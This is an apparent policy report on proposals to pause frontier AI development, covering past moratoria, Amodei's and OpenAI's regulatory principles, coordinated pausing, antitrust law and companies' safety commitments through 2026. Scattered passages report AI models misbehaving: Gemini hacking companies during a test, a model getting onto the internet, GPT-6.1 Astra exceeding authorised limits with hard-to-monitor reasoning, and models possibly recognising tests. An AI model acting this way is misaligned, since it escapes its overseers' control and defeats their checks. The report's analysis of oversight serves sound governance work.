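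The comparison with nuclear testing is weaker on how easily violations can be detected and how much a violator could gain. Other countries could detect large nuclear explosions from far away, but a training run can look like any other work in a data centre. Both superpowers also already had weapons that could destroy the other, so a few extra tests wouldn't have given either a decisive advantage, whereas a country that built superintelligence first might gain a lasting one.

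In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safety measures matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

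The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as experience and experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. This is the closest of the three cases to what supporters of an AI pause want, because the scientists stopped briefly and returned under rules that matched the risk.

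They also had an easier job. A small community did most of the research with public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded two months before the guidelines came out. Researchers could weaken their bacteria so they wouldn't survive outside a laboratory, and could test whether this worked without risking a disaster. AI developers have billions of dollars at stake and no equally trusted way to weaken a model while studying its dangerous abilities.

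In the third, narrower case, the American government paused new funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. Advisers studied the risks and benefits during the pause. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of individual projects before funding.

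The government had said that the pause on gain-of-function funding would last until there was a new policy. That policy set up a review process, but critics complained that the reviewers saw too few projects and worked in secret. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again while officials wrote a stricter policy. A regulatory pause on AI could end the same way, with a review that meets the formal condition for ending the pause but leaves people as worried as before.

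The government could enforce that pause by withholding its own grants, but this gave it no direct power over privately funded work. Frontier AI developers depend mainly on investors and customers, so a government would have to forbid the work rather than decline to fund it. Reviewers could also read a written proposal for each virus project in advance, but they could learn little from a plan for a training run about what the model will be able to do.

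None of these moratoria lasted more than about three years. A five-year pause on AI would have to hold for longer and against much stronger commercial interests.

### What could societies do with the time?

Most plans for a pause are about technical research, but some supporters care at least as much about institutions. They want countries to examine how a few competing companies came to decide how fast AI developed, then set up public processes to make that decision instead. They also want to improve how societies form shared judgements and make decisions together, because they blame the race on failures in both.

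Some of the proposals are more specific and cover technologies older than AI. People could have a right to speak to a human when dealing with a large company, and to appeal to one when a computer makes an important decision about them. The law could restrict manipulative systems and stop companies or fraudsters from using AI to imitate someone's face or voice. It could also require companies that train AI on people's data to pay those people or let them opt out.

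Most of these measures don't need a moratorium. A legislature could create a right of appeal next month while frontier development continued. A pause would help mainly with rules that go out of date quickly, such as those for manipulative systems, and with changes that take years, such as retraining workers or reforming unemployment insurance. But it could also reduce the pressure to act, if voters stopped worrying once development paused.

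Overly ambitious social reforms would make a poor condition for ending a moratorium. A country can't verify that its collective judgement has improved enough to handle superintelligence, and opponents of AI could always argue that it hadn't. Finke's proposal is more workable. Each country would publish its plans for handling domestic disruption and say how it intended to act internationally once advanced AI existed. Governments could check that the plans existed, and outside experts could point out which ones lacked substance.

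### Where should AI governance end up?

Most supporters of a pause see it as a means to an end. PauseAI says that its real goal is to prevent catastrophe, and that humanity shouldn't build superintelligent systems unless it knows how to keep them safe and under control. That leaves open what a safe world with advanced AI would look like. Some researchers argue that AI governance needs a stated end point, much as a military campaign needs a theory of how it will be won. Otherwise, groups that support the same law may be working towards incompatible futures.

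One possible end point is a permanent moratorium on AI beyond some level. Another is a single, well-controlled AI system or agency powerful enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. A third is a world where defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, stay ahead of attacks that use AI.

A permanent moratorium would face the same problem as the hardwired pause, but for longer. If training became three times as efficient each year, after ten years a developer could match a training run of 10²⁵ operations with about five days' work on a single H100. Governments would then have to control small computers as well as data centres, unless they had also stopped research into efficiency or progress had reached a natural limit. A single dominant AI could enforce the ban, but somebody would have to build it first and get it right, since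 a mistake might be irreversible. Building defences would be less drastic, but nobody knows whether they can stay ahead of attackers, and companies may earn more from products that help attackers as well as defenders.

Plan A's pause has a set end date, running from 2035 to 2040. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario that sets out the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Instead, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and stop once AI matches top human experts. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict it. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

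The reason for resuming is that treaties don't last forever. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the example of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years. If an AI deal would eventually fail too, it may be better to build superintelligence under good conditions than in a race after the deal collapses. The group is also sympathetic to an alternative called Plan S, which would not allow more capable systems early in the deal. Plan S looks better than Plan A if the deal is stable and more capable models would add little to safety research.

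In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, suggests asking any politician with an AI policy where it ends up. Supporters of concessions can fairly be asked this too, since outside audits and waiting periods don't settle what should happen once AI can do all the research itself. But it would be unreasonable to reject a useful law because its sponsors hadn't planned the next fifty years, since a pause or an audit can be worth having under several different long-term outcomes.

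A moratorium's terms should depend on whether it is meant to be permanent. People who want a permanent ban need controls on chips and research that can last for decades, and have little reason to keep frontier laboratories ready to restart. People who want development to resume need those laboratories, or similar organizations, to keep their staff and test new safety methods throughout the pause. The people drafting the law will have to choose between these aims, even if the coalition that campaigned for a halt did not.

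## What could companies be made to concede instead?

A concession leaves a company free to keep building, so its value depends on what the company must do, who checks, and what happens if the company doesn't comply. Some concessions only give outsiders information, while others let them stop the company's work. Amodei's second essay offers both kinds, and Common Dreams notes that it has more detail and more explicit limits than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

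### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to impose five duties on frontier companies but not on smaller ones. Compliance would be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

| Principle | What the company must do | Who checks | What happens if it fails | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts training or internally using a new frontier model, and report serious incidents | Independent auditors | Others learn of the problem, but the work can continue | Very little |
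| Testing and audits | Submit models to tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks | Government agencies or testers they license | A regulator can block release, training or internal use | Only when the regulator blocks something |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | The evaluators | They report it, and a regulator has to act | No |
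| Waiting period | Keep a much more capable model out of work on later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work | Embedded evaluators, in practice | An agency can extend the wait | Yes, modestly |
| Capability thresholds | Improve safety in step with the model's abilities | A qualified agency, which also sets the thresholds | A regulator can block training or deployment | Yes, if the thresholds are low enough |

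Several of these duties begin before release, which matters because much has gone wrong inside the companies. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. Amodei would require companies to assess their security before a training run, when weaknesses are still easy to fix.

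Risk assessments are the easiest of the five duties to satisfy on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz supports them but can't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework written for California's AI safety law and a separate policy that it treats as its real one. Independent auditors could catch false statements, but they would have more trouble with an accurate report that leaves out awkward facts. Under Amodei's plan, companies could also show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it, so the public would depend on those readers to warn of any problems.

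The testing duty is much stronger because a regulator could act on the results. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog, outlines how testers would also try to break the security around the company's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets. The regulator could block even internal use, but only through a defined administrative process.

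That requirement would improve on how Washington has acted so far. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department lifted its June order against Anthropic's newest models within weeks, after informal negotiations. A company facing such an order doesn't know what it has to prove, and the public can't tell why officials changed their minds. A defined process would require officials to give reasons and would probably let the company appeal, though appeals would also give a rich company a way to delay a block.

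The other duties are hard to enforce without embedded evaluators, though evaluators alone would not slow AI development. Unlike an outside auditor who visits twice a year, an evaluator with an employee's access can see which model wrote last week's training code. The evaluator can also compare what the company tells regulators with what its engineers do. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's September essay as saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

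The fifth principle, capability thresholds, could slow development most. Amodei prefers it to a cap on compute, and wants the authorities to block models that pass a set level of ability without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would choose the levels. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no specific levels, and suggests CAISSI, a federal body that already works with Anthropic on testing, as an example of such an agency.

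A capability threshold tracks danger better than a compute cap, because developers can now get more ability out of the same compute. It is harder to apply in time, though, because a regulator can calculate a training run's compute in advance but can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. To block a run before it produces something dangerous, the regulator would have to test intermediate versions of the model during training.

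Thresholds also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. Under the testing principle, a regulator blocks a model after finding an unacceptable risk, whereas the threshold principle requires a company whose model has passed the threshold to show that its safeguards are good enough. So Amodei's fifth principle is a conditional pause, though he opposes pausing, and a low enough threshold would stop the leading companies immediately.

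Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they passed all the tests and obeyed every AI law. This would give them some reason to look for dangers that the regulator didn't think of.

### How much would a waiting period cost?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would keep automated research from running out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

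As an illustration, suppose a company's researchers must wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, to use a new model. With their current models they work 1.5 times as fast as they would with no AI, and the new model would raise this to 2 times. Over the 75 days, they would do 112.5 days' worth of unaided human work with the old model, compared with 150 with the new one. Once they had the new model, they would need about 19 days to make up the 37.5-day difference, so the wait would set the company back by about 19 days.

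The general formula is

delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

On the same assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay research by about 3.5 days. Under the formula, a wait delays research more when the new model is a bigger improvement. If a model raised research speed from 2 to 10 times the unaided rate, a 75-day wait would delay research by 60 days. This is a good feature, because people most need time to examine what they have made after a sudden jump.

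The calculation covers a single model. Over several generations, the wait has a larger effect than it does for one model, but a less complete one than the control rod comparison suggests. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each new model doubles research speed and takes 240 days of unaided work to create, and that the team starts at twice the unaided speed.

| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 75-day wait |
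|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 218 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 278 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 315 |
| Fifth | Day 233 | Day 345 |

Without a waiting period, the gap between models halves each time, so in theory the team finishes an unlimited number of models before day 240. Real developers couldn't do this, because training takes weeks and experiments need chips. The waiting period delays the fifth model by nearly four months, a substantial gain, but the gaps still shrink from 98 days to 30. From the third model onwards, the team finishes each successor in less than 75 days by using older models whose waiting period has ended.

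This largely confirms the objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, who called the proposed waits "too fast" and said Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Amodei could reply that an agency could extend the initial 60 to 90 days, and that the thresholds might stop a model altogether. Those are fair replies, but both depend on an agency deciding to act, while the part of the rule that applies automatically lets research keep accelerating.

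A bill could fix two other weaknesses. The wait would apply only to a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, so a company could release a series of small improvements internally and never trigger it. To prevent this, lawmakers could count improvements cumulatively from the last model that completed a wait. They would also need to define the exemption for safety work. If a new model repairs faulty training environments, its successor will probably behave better and perform its tasks better. The company would call the repairs safety research, and an evaluator might have trouble disagreeing.

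A required minimum interval between frontier models would be simpler and would limit how short the gaps could become. None of the five principles includes one.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They propose two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

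Unlike most arguments about alignment, Altman and Brockman's case for the first principle applies even to a perfectly aligned AI, which they say might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to justify building the most capable system possible, because people would still have to decide how much of the world's decision-making to hand over.

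They want to measure progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the tester records the probability *p* that the model had given to the word that actually came next. Over *n* words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing at random among eight words. Lower perplexity is better.

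The measure takes few resources and is hard to fake by deliberately underperforming on one kind of task, but it has serious limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Models also divide text into different units, and the score depends on which text the testers use. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but it calculates them on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

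Perplexity also doesn't measure intelligence relative to people. In a 2022 experiment, people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even small language models of the time. If the limit were a certain margin better than human perplexity, models would have broken it years ago. Perplexity could still help an agency compare models and notice an unusually large jump.

Altman and Brockman choose a better first criterion. They would make progress past the first threshold depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's own results show why this needs a separate test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one internal test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra only 3.4%. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor.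 Judged only on behaviour, Astra would have counted as clear progress, but a monitorability standard might have held it back.

The proposal is much less enforceable than Amodei's. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it, and it gives governments no specific role. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

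The two proposals could still be useful together. Amodei proposes an agency with the power to block a model but no way to measure when it has passed a threshold. OpenAI's proposal includes such a measure, though an incomplete one, and specifies what to check first. The agency could treat a large drop in perplexity as a reason to test a model's abilities and monitorability before letting training continue. Embedded evaluators could calculate the perplexity themselves on a common set of texts.

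### Halting together

Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They give the example of OpenAI's September pause, which they say had a real competitive cost. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a remedy for this problem in September 2023, when both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

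1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed, and its developer contains it and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the safeguards meet a set standard.

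Alaga and Schuett propose a conditional pause across the whole industry, triggered by a result at any one company. Developers would pause training, fine-tuning and deployment, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing research that might help others build such models. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop doing the research.

If companies agree to pause together, each loses much less by being honest about a dangerous result. If Anthropic found that its new model could design a dangerous pathogen and paused alone, OpenAI and Google could overtake it. If all three paused, Anthropic would keep its place. But a company would still have a reason not to test thoroughly, since it could continue if it found nothing. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the evaluations, and suggest whistleblower programmes or an outside body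 with the right to read documents and interview staff.

The scheme also needs a definition of "similar", which the paper leaves open. Two models could resemble each other in architecture, size, training data or compute and still have different abilities. A broad definition would let one careless company halt all its rivals, while a narrow one would let a rival argue that its model was different enough to continue. Alaga and Schuett also don't say what result should count as a failure. They want the threshold high enough that pauses are rare but low enough to catch a dangerous model.

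In a survey of 51 experts, 93% at least somewhat agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That question was about a single laboratory's duty, though, and a joint pause raises a legal problem that one laboratory pausing alone doesn't.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they produce. Companies that agree not to train or sell their best models are restricting output by any ordinary definition. Anyone who shows that an illegal agreement harmed their business can recover three times their losses.

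Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the ban and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Regulators also have reason to distrust joint safety work by rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing the controls, and the companies settled.

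Pausing together might still be legal. Companies often write safety standards together, and a short halt after a specific, documented danger would be easier to defend than a general agreement to go slowly. But no court has ruled on a coordinated pause, and a company's lawyers will usually advise against being the test case. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

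Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which carry different legal risks. In the first, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, so there is no agreement to challenge or enforce. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. This commitment is stronger, but it carries the greatest antitrust risk.

The third version has one auditor test several developers' models and tell all the developers when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. It would help with one, because rivals wouldn't need to exchange commercial secrets. But the companies would still be agreeing with each other to stop work, and American courts can treat an arrangement made through a go-between as a conspiracy among them.

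Under the fourth version, the law would require the evaluations and the pause. This removes most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. Congress could also leave the scheme voluntary and exempt it from antitrust law. In 2020 the federal government used the Defense Production Act to give competing medical suppliers antitrust protection while they coordinated their response to the pandemic.

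OpenAI's plan for companies to agree on standards has the same weakness as the second version. Standards set by a government would be safer legally. Companies don't need permission to ask for them, since American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation.

### Can anyone judge a model case by case?

Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably identify dangerous models, Common Dreams reports. They warn that under Amodei's rules companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A false assurance could be worse than none if it persuaded politicians and the public to stop worrying.

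Their objection is strongest against approvals. A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, because the testers have watched it happen. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, since the testers may have missed something or the model may have recognised the test. So it makes sense for a regulator to block models that fail, but not to certify the rest as safe. An honest report would list what the testers tried and how long they spent.

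It is harder to decide what should happen when testers can't tell whether a model is safe. Astra, for example, behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. If a regulator could block only models it had found dangerous, a model with inconclusive results would go ahead. The law could instead require a company to show that any model above the threshold was safe enough, in which case an inconclusive test would count as a failure.

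Putting the burden of proof on the company answers much of Westover and Sheffield's objection, but it might also stop frontier development for a long time. If they are right about the science, nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for the most capable models. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, so he should expect companies to be able to meet such a standard. A legislator could test how firmly he believes this by asking whether he would accept "we don't know" as grounds for a block.

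Some concessions don't depend on judging a model. A regulator can check whether a company kept a new model out of its research for 75 days, reported an incident within the deadline or stored its weights securely. These duties protect less against an unknown danger, but a company can't satisfy them just by passing a flawed test.

### Would the rules favour the companies asking for them?

Critics have accused the leading developers of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping the laws meant to control them for their own benefit, in this case by keeping competitors out. David Sacks raised this suspicion in September. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge about the second essay, saying that the leading laboratories can afford large legal teams and would write the rules and shut others out.

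The economics behind this are sound, because some costs of complying with a law are about the same whatever a company's size. An annual bill of $20 million for audits and legal work would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

Amodei's proposal largely avoids this for small companies by exempting them. Companies that train frontier models already spend so much on chips that audits would add little to their costs. The risk is greater for a company just below the frontier, which would have to build a compliance department as it caught up. The law could phase in the duties, or the government could pay for a new entrant's first tests.

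The waiting period might even work against the leading company. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, the leader would have to wait while its followers freely used their own best models. That would narrow its lead, which a rule designed to protect incumbents probably wouldn't do.

The companies' motives still deserve scrutiny. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns were genuinely held, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. According to a September report from Mozilla, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A law that made downloadable models harder to release would help the closed companies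 whether or not it made anyone safer, so legislators should look especially for such clauses. They can judge them by their effects without knowing what Amodei or Altman wants.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the more basic objection that the AI industry shouldn't set its own pace or design its own supervision. Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, was responding to the September essay, which proposed that companies begin by volunteering. He grants that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but thinks it clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions.

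Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and Karpf replied that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to. Without such a requirement, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he worries that an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply there, and might hesitate to write a damning report about a future employer.

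Hot Air goes further and says the whole field of AI safety depends on Anthropic's money and personal connections. This is an exaggeration, since Amodei would also allow government agencies to do the testing, but the field is small and many of its members know each other.

Amodei's November essay answers part of Karpf's objection. He asks for the law to require evaluators and says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This doesn't solve the problem of who pays the evaluators or who chooses them.

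There is good evidence that those arrangements matter. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In a two-year experiment, economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. A law on AI evaluators could copy all three changes, funded by a levy on frontier companies. It could also bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it.

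Another option is an industry body with legal powers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in the summer, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by its members, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A similar structure would let an AI regulator pay competitive salaries and hire quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new public agency that would also protect competition and personal data, because they think narrow fixes for a few frontier companies would leave older problems with the technology industry unaddressed. Congress could create either, but Karpf's objection would apply in full to an industry body without a public regulator above it.

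Legal authority only helps if regulators use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had the access that Amodei wants for AI evaluators and had found many of the bank's weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An AI law could set a deadline for fixing each serious problem and require the company to stop the affected work if it missed the deadline.

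## Do AI companies keep the commitments they make?

The leading AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023. Nearly all were voluntary, so a company that broke one risked its reputation but not a fine.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangers before release, to tell governments and each other about dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following July.

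The wording gave companies a lot of leeway. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so read literally it didn't cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only the staff who need model weights access them, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count.

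The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security, have good reasons not to describe it, and score zero. A company could also get credit for describing a practice that it didn't follow. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and some of the other companies barely develop models of their own. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. OpenAI, for example, had outsiders attack GPT-4 before its release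 in March 2023, months before it promised such testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did to meet it.

A later case bears on the promise to share information about dangers. Google disclosed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a security test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google may have told officials privately, but it told the public only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

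In May 2024, 16 companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

By METR's count, 12 companies had published frameworks by March 2025, though xAI's was a draft and the company then missed its own deadline for the final version. So a majority published a framework, which anyone could check by looking at a website on a given date. It is much harder to tell whether they would keep the more important promise, because each company sets its own limit and decides for itself whether a model has passed it.

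### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out a series of safety levels that required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. It also committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic first retreated on a smaller point, its promise to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because testers thought the model might help novices make biological weapons, but it had not fully defined level 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated, pointed to a revision from October 2024, and said its current policy did define the abilities that would require level 4. But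 Anthropic had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised, and it showed that it had dropped that promise only in a marked-up PDF, not in its main list of changes.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it offered regular reports on its models' risks and a published roadmap of safety goals.

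Anthropic's main reason was the usual objection to pausing alone, that the least careful developers would then set the pace. It added that careful developers would lose the chance to study the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it made little sense for one company to make promises while competitors were racing ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but took it as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a fixed line, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

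Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause achieves little. But the company made its promise in 2023, when it was already obvious that rivals might carry on. By 2026 it had far more revenue and a far stronger position to lose. It announced the change openly, so critics could object and employees could decide whether to stay, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the original text.

A weaker promise remains. Amodei wrote in his November essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe.

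### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back some of their work later in the year.

| What the company did | What prompted it | Who could check it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI itself | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
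| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models (September) | A model got onto the internet through a configuration error | OpenAI itself, although METR and Redwood had reviewed some safeguards | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Anyone could see that the planned release was off, but not the test results | No fixed end |
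| Anthropic let in embedded evaluators (autumn) | Amodei's September essay | The evaluators | Continuing, with less access than promised |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before new models help with research (November) | Worry about recursive self-improvement | Embedded evaluators, if they can see which models researchers use | Too new to judge |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (November) | A decision to raise its own standards | Embedded evaluators, if they can see training jobs | At least six weeks, until January |

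Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed a failure. They showed real restraint but ended within weeks. Shelving a finished model is a stronger sign of restraint, because the company had already paid to train it. According to KTVU, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

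That last number is relevant to Anthropic's 2023 promise to protect model weights. Amodei says the total is typical of what AI-assisted searches are finding across the industry. If so, a company could have kept the promise by 2023 standards and still have been badly exposed three years later, because the tools for finding weaknesses had improved so much. A promise to keep weights "secure" therefore needs a standard that someone updates as those tools improve.

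Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He could be right even if, as Lifland's group estimates, such a delay holds up dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic may lose customers through the delay without making much difference to the danger. In that case, the delay is better evidence that the company is willing to give up business for safety than of progress on safety.

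The timing makes that evidence a little stronger. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic now has shareholders who may resent further delays, but it also has a new reason to describe its safety measures accurately, because American law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about something important. That law protects people against a false claim that training has stopped, but the company could still openly decide to start again.

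Scripps News also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. It notes that the company kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its strongest lines, so the scope of the pause is unclear.

Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had the access that Amodei proposed in September. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. This partly breaks a promise less than three months old, but it is understandable because an evaluator who moves to a rival could take valuable methods along. A law punishing evaluators who leak would give companies less of an excuse to withhold access.

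### The White House Accord

OpenAI's September pause was still in force on the 29th, when Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the company's behalf. Trump signed too, as did the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page text with four layers of control:

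1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

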